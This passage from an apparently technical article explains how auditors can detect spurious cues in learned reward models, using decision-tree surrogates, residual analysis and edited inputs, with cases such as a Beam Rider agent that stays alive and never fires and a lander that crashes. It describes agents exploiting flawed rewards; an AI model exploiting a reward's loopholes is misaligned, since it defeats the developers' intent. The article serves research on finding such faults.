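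Comparing the LIME and Gini importance rankings can help when the cue is on the list. If an auditor runs LIME on the network with the rare cue, and half of the altered copies contain the cue, LIME ranks the cue above the concept. This is because switching the cue on adds 3 to the reward, while switching the concept from bad to good adds 2. Gini importance ranks the concept above the cue, and this disagreement would draw attention to the cue. But if the auditor runs LIME on the one-test tree instead of the network, both methods give the cue no importance and the rankings agree.

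A cue that is missing from the list cannot appear in either ranking. In the Seaquest illustration, the network gives "enemy destroyed" a weight of 0.2 and the score display 0.8, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. Suppose the auditor omits the display but lists "submarine surfaces", which is independent of both and has a weight of 0.3. The overall ranking puts "enemy destroyed" first, since it takes over most of the display's effect. The local ranking depends on how the auditor computes it:

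| Source of the local ranking | Effect of "enemy destroyed" | Effect of "submarine surfaces" | Same order as the overall ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate | 0.96 | 0.3 | Yes |
| The network, on similar recorded frames | 0.96 | 0.3 | Yes |
| The network, on frames edited to change the enemy but not the display | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

The rankings disagree only when the edited frames are used, and that disagreement does not identify the display. If surfacing had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the rankings would agree in all three cases. Agreement therefore cannot rule out a feature missing from the list, whichever of these versions Russell and Santos used.

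### Reading reward trees with named features

The best evidence that people can find faults by reading trees comes from trees that are themselves the reward function. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned such trees from about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of human time. Each test in a tree compares one feature, such as the distance to a goal, with a threshold.

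Their program first estimates a score for each recording from the comparisons, then spreads it evenly over the recording's time steps. It grows the tree with the usual squared-error rule and prunes it with a penalty on leaves. The even spread is simple, but it gives some credit to anything that often accompanies success.

In a task called RoboCar, a simulated car has to reach a goal placed at random. After training on comparisons by 62 people, some agents reached the goal, but others stayed near their starting height on the map. Bewley and Lecue found the reason in the tree. Its first two tests sensibly gave the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. Further down, the tree penalised leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the vertical axis, and inside the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal.

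The car always starts facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach. In most of the successful recordings, it therefore drove straight ahead inside the corridor, and the tree rewarded the corridor as well as the goal. Tien and colleagues found the same kind of causal confusion in neural networks. The tree also let Bewley and Lecue break down an agent's reward by leaf. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and still scored among the top 10% of episodes on the learned reward.

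In the FoodLava maze task, the learned reward covered the whole upper third of the maze because most recordings that reached that area went on to the food. In a third task, a lunar lander earned a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When the human judge spread the same number of comparisons over a longer period of training, the new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer.

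Bewley and colleagues later applied the method to simulated aircraft, using preferences generated from a known reward. In one task, the agent had to follow another jet at a distance of 20 without dropping below an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and captured the altitude limit. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it did not capture the ideal distance. It also used features that were not part of the true reward. One leaf contained a single time step, in which the jets were more than 73 apart. That time step got a high reward because it came from one of the ten best recordings.

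These errors occurred even though the tree's predictions fit the true reward well overall, with a correlation of 0.90. Some may have been harmless or even useful. For example, one of the extra features penalised moving away from the other jet, and the agent did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward.

Bewley and colleagues also compared the usual squared-error rule for choosing tests with a preference rule, which chose the test that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences. They measured the agent's performance loss on a scale where 0 matches training on the true reward and 1 matches acting at random. The preference rule reduced the median loss from 0.28 to 0.12 in one task, from 0.13 to 0.04 in the second, and from 0.06 to 0.05 in the third.

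An auditor could likewise choose tests that reproduce a network's preferences, which are what its training constrained. The surrogate would still miss the rare cue, because only about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one state with the cue.

The corridor and the extra aircraft features showed up because the developers had supplied them as inputs. The readers also had help, since Bewley and Lecue examined the RoboCar tree after seeing its agents fail, and Bewley and colleagues had the true reward for comparison. An auditor usually has neither an observed failure nor the true reward, and would have to notice from the tree alone that facing away from the goal should not earn a reward.

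### Reading reward trees that take raw inputs

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained reward trees on raw inputs, including images, so that people could find faults before training an agent.

An ordinary tree sends each input down one path. Gradual training requires a smoother version, so Kalra and Brown's trees send each input left or right with a probability. For an input x, the probability of going left at a test is

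p = σ(β(x·w + b))

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the decision sharper. In the trees for Atari games, each test first applies a small set of learned filters to the image. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching each leaf, and the reward is

r(x) = sum over leaves of (probability of reaching the leaf × reward at the leaf)

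Some of the trees had leaves whose rewards came from a fixed list, and others had leaves that could take any value between a minimum and a maximum. Training used the same cross-entropy loss on preferences as an ordinary reward network.

The formula gives the soft output, which mixes all the leaves. The hard output uses only the most probable leaf and is much easier to trace. If an input has a 70% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft output is 0.7 and the hard output is 1. Reading the tree as a set of definite decisions therefore gives only an approximation to the soft reward.

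The clearest result comes from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The true reward is 1 when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown trained a tree with three tests and four leaves on 2,000 comparisons of recordings from a random agent. In those recordings, the pole usually fell long before the cart left the permitted range, so the preferences contained little information about position.

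They drew a heat map of each test over the two inputs, pole angle and cart position. The tree rewarded small angles but had no clear boundary on position. To check whether this mattered, they trained agents and started the cart either near the centre or at the limit of the permitted range. These are the average true returns over ten runs, out of 200:

| Start | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network | True reward |
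|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the limit | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

Agents trained on the tree did about as well as agents trained on the true reward when they started from the centre, so watching those runs would not have revealed the fault. When they started at the limit, they balanced the pole but did not stay within the range. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", by analogy with a silent bug in a program.

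The tree's size may also have contributed. A state earns the true reward only if it passes four checks, two on the angle and two on the position, but each path through this tree has only two tests. With hard routing, a path that uses both tests on the angle cannot test the position. The neural network had no such limit and failed in the same way, so the biased recordings are probably the main cause. But a small surrogate could miss the same boundary even if the network it approximates were sound.

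This example also involves a missing feature rather than a spurious one. To notice this, someone reading the tree has to know that position should matter.

### Breakout and Beam Rider

For Atari games, Kalra and Brown sorted the frames at each test from most to least likely to go left, and showed the first and last. They used existing recordings of the games and masked the score.

In Breakout, the tree separated frames with many missing bricks from frames with few, and gave more reward when more bricks were missing. The researchers found no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points. Bricks go missing because of earlier hits, so missing bricks and hits normally occur together.

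In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the tree gave a reward of 1 when the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship and 0 just after the hit. The screen flashes yellow both after a hit and when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree did not distinguish the two events. The agents moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

The interpretation rests on a few extreme frames, so it is less certain than the CartPole one. The agents' behaviour fits it but does not confirm it, because agents trained with T-REX behaved the same way. T-REX is the neural-network method from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, and nobody showed that its Beam Rider network had confused the flashes. A fault in a tree only suggests that a network trained on the same data may also have one.

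The trees also cost some performance. Kalra and Brown trained some of them with a penalty that encouraged each test to send inputs left and right equally often, because otherwise some leaves were never reached. They report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs:

| Reward function | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
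|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard output | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard output | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

One tree has a higher mean than T-REX in Breakout, but only because a few runs did very well. On the interquartile mean, T-REX scores well above the trees in both games. The best tree in each game uses the soft output, which is harder to read.

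Larger trees were also hard to read. Kalra and Brown built grids of handwritten digits in which each square's reward was the value of its digit. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree of depth 2 was enough, and its heat maps showed recognisable strokes. For all ten digits they used a tree of depth 4, with 15 tests and 16 leaves, and found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits. Agents trained on this tree's soft output earned 97.3% of the best possible return, close to the 97.7% earned by agents trained on the neural network. The soft output predicted 90.8% of held-out preferences correctly, but the hard output predicted only 81.8%.

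### Distilling an existing network into a tree

Kalra and Brown trained their trees directly on preferences, so the trees are not surrogates in the sense an auditor needs. As future work, the researchers proposed distillation, which would train a tree to reproduce the outputs of an existing reward network with a known fault. No published study appears to have done this yet.

The nearest work on language models is by Li (2025), who used the five human ratings in HelpSteer2 to train decision trees that predict which of two answers various language models prefer. This is close to an audit with a fixed feature list, but the trees predict a language model's choice between answers, not a reward network's numerical output. Correctness and helpfulness are also so closely correlated in these ratings that small changes in the data could determine which one a tree uses.

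Two other approaches explain language reward models without a tree, so the auditor doesn't have to fit every answer into a small set of leaves. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's choice between two answers by comparing it with the model's choices between altered versions. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to describe the reward model's scoring rules in words, using how the reward model scores rewritten answers as feedback. These descriptions can also guide the creation of new training data to correct a bias.

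Researchers often distill policies, the parts of agents that choose actions, into trees, and some of the methods would carry over to rewards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Trees that grew step by step, with uneven branches, approached the original controller's performance with fewer tests than full trees trained all at once. In the full trees, a change near the top could alter everything below it. Uneven growth may suit a reward network with a rare cue, since one branch can go deep while the others stay short.

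*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures a policy's performance after each pruning step. An auditor could do the same for a reward tree and record which features disappear at each step and the highest reward the tree still predicts. In the rare-cue example, the highest predicted reward falls from 4 to about 1 when pruning removes the last test on the cue, while R² falls by only 0.02.

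For trees with soft tests, *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) encourages each test to depend mainly on a few inputs. This should make a tree over named features easier to read, but it would help less with images, where a single pixel means little.

Readable tests also need meaningful feature names. The human study in *ReShap* (2026) used questions with values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A person can follow those numbers to the right leaf without learning whether the reward should depend on Feature 2.

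*ReShap* measures fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. In two Atari games, some of the recordings contained only one action, so a rule that always chose that action would have matched the policy every time. Reward networks pose a similar problem in games where points are rare, because a tree that always predicts zero is almost exactly right on most frames. That tree's R² would be zero or slightly below. R² is therefore the better measure here, although it can miss a rare cue.

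## Analysing the residual

A surrogate's residuals contain everything that the network responds to and the surrogate leaves out. This may include spurious cues, harmless differences, errors from the surrogate's overly simple form, and legitimate concepts that nobody listed. The auditor should first remove the harmless differences, then separate out the errors from the simple form, before looking for spurious cues.

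Residual analysis needs held-out data, because a surrogate fits its own training examples too closely and its residuals there are too small. The auditor can fit the surrogate on one half of the data, compute residuals on the other half, and then swap the halves. Answers to the same prompt, or frames from the same recording, should stay in the same half. Otherwise a flexible model can do well by recognising a prompt or recording it has already seen.

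### Removing differences that cannot matter

The surrogate's constant term absorbs any constant in the reward, but offsets that vary from prompt to prompt can make R² misleading. Suppose a reward model gives 5 to a wrong answer and 6 to a correct one on an easy prompt, and −2 and −1 on a hard prompt. A surrogate whose only feature is "correct" predicts every preference but has an R² of only 0.02, while one whose only feature is "the prompt is easy" predicts none of them and has an R² of 0.98.

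To fix both problems, the auditor subtracts each prompt's average from the network's outputs and from every feature. "Correct" then has an R² of 1, while "the prompt is easy" becomes zero for every answer and drops out.

These offsets are large in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variance in six reward models' scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share ranged from 34% to 64%, on data where human ratings hardly differed between prompts. An R² computed without removing the offsets could therefore mostly measure how well the surrogate predicts them, even though preference training does not determine them.

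An offset cannot affect a choice between answers to one prompt, but it matters if developers use the reward model to score answers to many prompts and keep the best for training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30% of answers this way. Subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated answers, lowered the mean human rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An auditor of a model used this way should keep the offsets and try to explain them.

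Subtracting each prompt's average can also remove evidence of a cue. If every recorded answer to a prompt sounds confident, the subtraction removes any effect of confidence, even though the network may still reward it. This is a realistic worry. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, 44% to 59% of the variance still lay between the groups of answers, so much of the offset seems to come from what the answers in a group have in common. Collecting more varied answers to each prompt would help.

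In games and robotics, where an agent collects reward over many steps, there is another kind of harmless difference, called potential-based shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use it to simplify rewards before anyone tries to read them. Shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and changes the reward for a move from state s to state s′ to

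r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and the network also adds 1 for each step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for each step away. Ignoring the discount, every route from a start six steps away collects exactly six extra points, however many detours it takes. The best route is therefore the same, but a surrogate with the single feature "reaches the goal" leaves a residual of about one point on every move. An auditor could easily mistake this for a spurious cue.

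Jenner and Gleave train a small network to find the potential that makes the reward simplest, for example by making most rewards close to zero. On a 10-by-10 grid, this recovered roughly the original reward from versions shaped by hand. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy, so those networks had probably not learned just a shaped version of the true reward. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, they also concluded that the remaining noise was likely a real error in the learned reward.

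An auditor could add a potential to a surrogate and fit both together. The potential has to be zero in final states, but it can still shift a lot of reward between moves. In Seaquest, the points earned in a move equal the displayed score after the move minus the score before it. A potential equal to minus the score would therefore cancel every reward except the last, which would become the total score. An audit that sampled only non-final frames would then find no reward to explain.

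Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make training easier or harder, so two equivalent rewards may produce different agents in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that when a language model receives one reward for a whole answer, shaping amounts to an offset for each prompt.

### Wrong form or missing information?

The remaining residual has two possible sources. Either the surrogate uses the concepts in the wrong way, or the concepts don't contain the information that the network uses. To separate the two, take all inputs with the same concept values and average the network's outputs over them. No surrogate built on those concepts can do better than this average, so

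mean squared residual = mean of (network − average)² + mean of (average − surrogate)²

The first term on the right measures missing information, and the second measures errors in the surrogate's form. The cross term is zero because the network's deviations from each group's average cancel out within that group.

The network that rewarded stereotyped job advice illustrates both. A weighted sum explained none of its rewards when the feature was the discrimination score, and it would do equally badly with the person's gender and the recommended job as two separate features. The reasons are different:

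| Features in the weighted sum | Mean squared residual | Due to form | Due to missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and job | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Discrimination score | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The auditor only needs a form that allows gender and job to interact in the first case, but the discrimination score requires another feature because no form will help.

Real data rarely contain many inputs with identical concept values, so the auditor fits a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same concepts and uses its held-out error to estimate the missing information. This estimate tends to be too high because the flexible model is also imperfect.

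Tan and colleagues report the numbers needed for this comparison for the scores they audited, including one that the lender Lending Club gives to loans. The last column is calculated from the errors they report.

| Score | Scale | Typical error, weighted sum | Typical error, random forest | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 to 10 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 8% |
| Chicago police | 0 to 500 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 35% |
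| Lending Club | 2 to 36 | 3.27 | 2.48 | 42% |

A better form would clearly help with the Chicago and Lending Club scores but would hardly help with COMPAS, where the problem is either missing features or too little data. Missing features are more likely, because adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made a similar comparison for language models choosing between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted three surrogates to the choices. One was a weighted sum of the four differences between the options. Another gave separate weights to one-step (low against medium) and two-step (low against high) differences. The most flexible was a lookup table that recorded how often the model chose each option for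 every combination of differences.

On held-out problems, the weighted sum predicted 80.39% of choices, the version with separate weights 80.45%, and the lookup table 80.56%. Functional form therefore accounts for almost none of the error. The lookup table may slightly understate how much form matters, because it falls back on the version with separate weights for combinations with few training examples.

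Much of the remaining 19% comes from inconsistent answers. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions, with the attributes and options in different orders, and asked for three answers to each. Two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time, so a surrogate that always predicts the same choice for a problem could be right at most about 85% of the time. A reward network normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone auditing it cannot attribute the residual to chance.

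The weighted sum and the lookup table were nearly equally accurate, but they disagreed on the most important attribute about 7% of the time in the three main sets of problems. Both probably still reflected real influences on the language model's choices. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the weighted sum ranked it as most important in under 2% of cases. They also examined 314 cases in which the weighted sum's top-ranked attribute differed from the one the language model named. Removing the weighted sum's attribute changed the choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the language model named.

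An auditor who skips this comparison can mistake an error in the surrogate's form for a spurious cue. Suppose a network scores answers with low, medium and high detail as 0, 1 and 1, and each level is equally common. A weighted sum fitted to these scores leaves residuals of −1/6, +1/3 and −1/6. If bullet lists appear in all the medium-detail answers and no others, they correlate perfectly with these residuals, even though the network ignores lists. A flexible model of detail leaves no residual, so this correlation disappears.

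Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, because ProPublica's analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age, as Rudin and colleagues point out.

### Testing a suspected cue

Once the surrogate has a suitable form, the auditor can check whether a suspected cue explains the residual. Simply correlating the cue with the residual greatly understates the cue's effect when it accompanies a listed concept.

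In the earlier Seaquest illustration, the network's output is 0.2x + 0.8z, where x is "enemy destroyed", z is "score digits change" and their correlation is 0.95. The surrogate uses only x, so its residual is 0.8u, where u is the part of z that x cannot predict. Most of the variation in z is shared with x, and the surrogate already accounts for that part, so the correlation between z and the residual is only 0.31. The auditor should first predict z from the concepts and subtract the prediction, which leaves u, and then correlate u with the residual. This adjusted correlation is 1.

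Real residuals also contain other things. Suppose they add a variance of 0.2, unrelated to either feature:

| | Unadjusted cue | Adjusted cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with residual, nothing else unexplained | 0.31 | 1 |
| Correlation with residual, other unexplained variance of 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Examples needed to detect it, in the second case | about 340 | about 30 |

The last row assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It also assumes that the features vary continuously and that the examples are independent, but successive frames of a game are not independent. If two yes-or-no events each happen in half of the frames, a correlation of 0.95 means that they differ in only 2.5% of frames. Nearly half of all random samples of 30 frames would then contain no frame where the events differ, and the test could not distinguish them. The auditor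 should search for frames where the two events differ instead of sampling at random.

The adjustment also gives the right weights. Regressing the residual on u gives a slope of 0.8, which is the network's weight on the display. Subtracting 0.95 × 0.8 from the surrogate's slope of 0.96 leaves 0.2, the network's weight on destroyed enemies. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the slope on an adjusted feature equals the weight it would get in a regression with all the features. If the surrogate is a flexible model rather than a weighted sum, the auditor should use an equally flexible model to predict the cue from the concepts.

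Some audits skip the surrogate and correlate each suspected cue directly with the reward. Oprea and Bâra (2026) do this in *Preference learning in shades of gray* for length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt, and find that each feature alone has a weak effect. A weak correlation doesn't rule out that the network relies on the cue. If a network computes quality minus half of length, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, then length is uncorrelated with the reward even though the network penalises it. A cue can also correlate strongly with the reward when the network doesn't use it. For example, the output of a network that rewarded only destroyed enemies would have a correlation of 0.95 with the score display.

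Adding the suspected cues to a regression that already contains the concepts avoids both errors. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) does this for the rewards in three environments for training language models. It predicts the reward from a judge's harmfulness score, then adds simple text features and measures how much R² rises. In two of the environments, harmfulness alone did not account for the reward, and the text features explained a sizeable part of the remainder. Hedging and deflection had the strongest effects among the linguistic features. In one of these environments, Therapy Talk, the harmfulness score carried almost no information about the reward, and even the full set of features explained little.

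If the auditor tests a hundred cues at the 5% level, about five will pass by chance. A threshold of 0.05% for each cue solves this and requires only a modest number of extra examples. In the case with other unexplained variance, the number needed rises from about 30 to about 70.

A cue can also predict the residual because it correlates with the cue the network rewards. Long answers tend to have more headings, so headings may predict the residual of a network that rewards only length. Testing the cues together helps if both are on the list of candidates, but to be sure, the auditor has to change the cue and check whether the network's output changes.

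### Searching for cues nobody named

The residual can also reveal cues that nobody suspected. In the example of the rare cue that added 3 points in 0.5% of states, the one-test tree omitted the cue, but its residual is about 2.99 in the 50 states with the cue and −0.015 in the other 9,950. Sorting the states by residual puts those 50 at the top of the list, where an auditor will see the cue straight away. This check takes almost no effort and should be part of every audit.

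Real lists are messier, because many unrelated things can produce a large residual. The auditor can train a second model to predict the residual from the raw text or images, without using the concepts. The auditor can already compute the residual exactly for any input, so this model is useful only if it is easier to understand than the network. A shallow tree over word counts is a good start. If it predicts held-out residuals, the words it uses are candidate cues. Failure doesn't rule out a pattern, because there may be one that word counts cannot express.

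The auditor can also group the inputs with the largest residuals by similarity and read a few from each group, keeping positive and negative residuals apart. Each group needs a comparison set with similar concept values but small residuals. Without one, the auditor might treat programming as distinctive of a group when most of the data is about programming. Lists of patterns found in preference data can supply more candidates, such as the didactic opening phrases that Ravuru and Srivastava found in mathematics answers or the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from embeddings. The auditor should test each candidate on fresh data, because any set of extreme cases has something in common by chance.

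Researchers outside reward learning have combined a readable model with a second model that fits the residual. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) first fits a logistic regression to loan data, then trains boosted trees, a flexible model, on the regression's residuals. For each borrower it calculates a ratio that is 1 when the trees add nothing. It classes predictions with a ratio of at least 0.9 as fully interpretable and those with a ratio below 0.7 as driven by machine learning.

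Marking the inputs on which the readable part fails would help an audit, but this ratio would not work for rewards. Preference data do not fix a reward's zero point, and adding 100 to every reward would make almost every prediction look fully interpretable. Comparing the residual with the typical difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

Some concept models have a similar second part. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes models that predict a label from named concepts plus additional information, because the concepts alone limit accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes tests on data sets with incomplete concept lists, like the list of an auditor who has forgotten a cue.

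An auditor who uses one of these designs should fit the concept part first and keep it fixed. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the extra channel is unconstrained and may carry information about the concepts as well as the label. If both parts train together, the channel can absorb effects of the concepts, which makes the residual seem harder to explain than it is. Fitting the concepts first has the opposite bias, because it attributes to them everything they share with the cue. The adjusted test corrects for this, but only for cues the auditor has named.

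### Comparing the network with real outcomes

An auditor who also knows what the network should have predicted can learn more from the residuals. Distill-and-Compare, the method that Tan and colleagues used on COMPAS, fits two models with the same form to the same features. The mimic model predicts the black box's scores, so it is a surrogate. The outcome model predicts the real outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended. Each model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. Subtracting one model's curve for a feature from the other's shows where the black box's scores depend on that feature differently than the real outcomes do. The auditor can do this with only a table of inputs, scores and outcomes, without querying the black box.

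The mimic models picked out the right features for the New York stop-and-frisk formula and, going by what the police said, for the Chicago score. The outcome model makes the Chicago result more convincing, because it gave importance to the eight features that the mimic model ignored. The mimic model therefore probably learned how the score works rather than just patterns in the world.

On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of previous offences but disagreed about race, gender and some ages. The mimic model rated defendants aged 18 and 19 as low risk, while the outcome model rated young people as the highest risk. Tan and colleagues are cautious about the reasons, noting that only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20 and that COMPAS may use a simpler form or features missing from the data.

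For a reward model, human ratings can replace outcomes. If the mimic model gives length a large weight and the model of human ratings gives it almost none, the reward model relies on length more than the raters did. If the raters also preferred long answers, both models will give length a similar weight and the comparison will show no problem.

Tan and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, which correlates the two models' errors. If the black box used a feature that is missing from the data and helps predict the outcome, both models lack it and should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that a feature is missing. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for the stop-and-frisk and Lending Club scores, and at most 0.03 for the Chicago score.

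The COMPAS correlation is clear but small, and it has other possible causes. Both models may do badly on the same people because those people belong to small groups with little data.

The test can also miss spurious cues. Suppose the true reward in Seaquest is x plus some random variation e, the network still computes 0.2x + 0.8z, and neither model has the score display as a feature. The mimic model's error is then 0.8u and the outcome model's error is e. These errors are uncorrelated because, once we know whether an enemy was destroyed, the display adds no information about the true reward. The test therefore detects no missing feature, although the network puts four times as much weight on the display as on destroyed enemies.

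Many spurious cues predict good outcomes only because they accompany a legitimate concept. If that concept is on the list, the cue does not help predict the outcome model's errors. The test is much better at finding legitimate features the auditor left off the list, or cues that carry some real information of their own. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that purely spurious cues are absent.

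An auditor can compare the surrogate's errors on human ratings with those on the reward model. If the ratings and the reward model differ from their surrogates in the same direction, the auditor has probably missed a concept that people care about, or a bias that they share with the model. If only the reward model differs from its surrogate, people do not share the preference, and those answers are the ones to read first.

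### How much a small residual can hide

A small residual does limit how much weight the network can put on an unlisted cue, but the limit depends on how well the listed concepts predict the cue. If ρ is the correlation between the cue and its best prediction from the concepts, then

weight on the cue ≤ √(residual variance / (1 − ρ²))

In the Seaquest illustration, where the residual variance is about 0.06 and the surrogate's weight on "enemy destroyed" is 0.96, the limits are:

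| Correlation between cue and concepts | Largest weight the cue could have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 1.77 |

An auditor could fairly conclude from this residual that the network gives little weight to any cue unrelated to the concepts. However, a cue that almost always accompanies a concept could still matter more than the concept itself. For a suspected cue, the auditor can measure its correlation with the concepts and report the corresponding limit on its weight, which is much more informative than R² alone.

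The limit applies to standardised weights, so rare cues need extra care. The cue that added 3 points in 0.5% of states has a standardised weight of only 0.21 because it is so rare.

A small residual also measures the surrogate's fit only on the data used to compute it. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines a reward's reliance on a set of features as the weights of its best linear approximation, which depend on the data as well as the reward. Training a model on the reward changes its answers, and both the weights and the residual may be different on the new answers. The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of audit data cannot show whether removing one bias has shifted the model's reliance to another. It recommends also checking answers produced by optimising the reward, either through training or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

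The second option takes little enough compute for any audit. With the rare cue, an auditor who repeatedly draws 200 states at random and keeps the one with the highest reward will find the cue in 63% of the states kept. The average residual of the one-test tree rises from 0 to about 1.9. Choosing high rewards also favours high residuals, so some rise is normal even for a sound network, and the auditor still has to look at what the selected states have in common.

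A large residual means that the surrogate describes the network poorly, so nobody should rely on the surrogate's rule. It does not show that the network is at fault. If the residual is still large after the auditor has removed the offsets and tried a flexible form, it points to missing or badly measured features, which may be legitimate. The auditor should then report how much variance remains unexplained and which cues have been tested, without describing the network as sound or faulty.

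## Changing the suspected cue and reaching a verdict

The network may not use a cue even if that cue explains the residuals. To test this, the auditor changes only that cue and checks whether the network's output changes.

### Making decoupled data

This test needs decoupled data, in which the cue and the concept it normally accompanies vary separately. For example, the invented Seaquest network computes 0.2x + 0.8z, where x is "enemy destroyed" and z is "score digits change". If each event happens in half of the frames, the standardised features are always +1 or −1. The surrogate in the table uses only x and was fitted to ordinary play, where the two events have a correlation of 0.95.

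| Enemy destroyed? | Digits change? | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Yes | No | −0.6 | 0.96 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 | −0.96 |
| No | No | −1.0 | −0.96 |

The surrogate is almost exact when both events happen or neither does, which is the case in nearly all ordinary frames. When only one happens, it gets the sign wrong. If the auditor collects equal numbers of frames for all four combinations and refits the surrogate with both features, the new fit recovers the weights 0.2 and 0.8.

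The quickest way to get the missing combinations in a game is to edit the pixels, but the edit has to alter the cue itself. The real Seaquest network takes four successive frames as input and responds when the score digits change. If the auditor added 500 to the score in all four frames, the digits would still change between frames, so the output might stay the same and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the score display. The auditor should instead freeze the digits when an enemy explodes, or make them change when nothing has happened.

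Altering the simulator takes more work but gives more natural inputs, because the game redraws the whole screen from its new state. It also suits robot tasks such as the feeding task, where an auditor could place the spoon behind the patient's head, a position that rarely appears in the recordings.

A fixed rule can make some text edits precisely. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tested a learned reward on 100 correct answers in each of four areas: common-sense questions, school mathematics, programming and database queries. Each answer had three variants: one made wrong by a small change, one with a harmless line added at the start, and one with both changes. To make an answer wrong, the rule might replace the final number of a calculation or turn "equal" into "not equal" in a program. Making an answer wrong lowered the reward in every area, and by more than adding the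 line did. The test is narrow because the added line never varies and the mathematics edit leaves the correct reasoning in place above a wrong result.

No fixed rule can make an answer more polite or less confident, so auditors usually ask a language model to rewrite it. They can also search existing data for cases where only the cue or only the concept is present. In the Seaquest illustration, 10,000 frames would contain about 250 such cases. These cases are realistic, but they may be unusual in other ways. For instance, long wrong answers may come mostly from hard prompts, so the auditor should compare them with short wrong answers to the same prompts.

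### Measuring the effect

An auditor of a language reward model can measure the effect of an edit by comparing the edited answer with a second answer to the same prompt. *DynaCF* (2026) removes surface properties, such as formatting or verbosity, from the preferred answer and leaves the rejected one unchanged. It then measures how much the gap between their rewards changes and whether the preference flips. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.2. If removing the headings lowers the first score to 2.0, the gap moves by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the preference flips, so the original preference depended on the headings.

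*DynaCF* uses the absolute size of the movement. An auditor should also keep the sign, because random effects of rewriting can cancel out in a signed average but always add to an absolute one. When *DynaCF* has no valid edit for an answer, it assigns a sensitivity of zero. This may be convenient in training, but in an audit it would make an untested answer look like evidence that the cue has no effect on the model.

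### Unnatural inputs and heavy-handed edits

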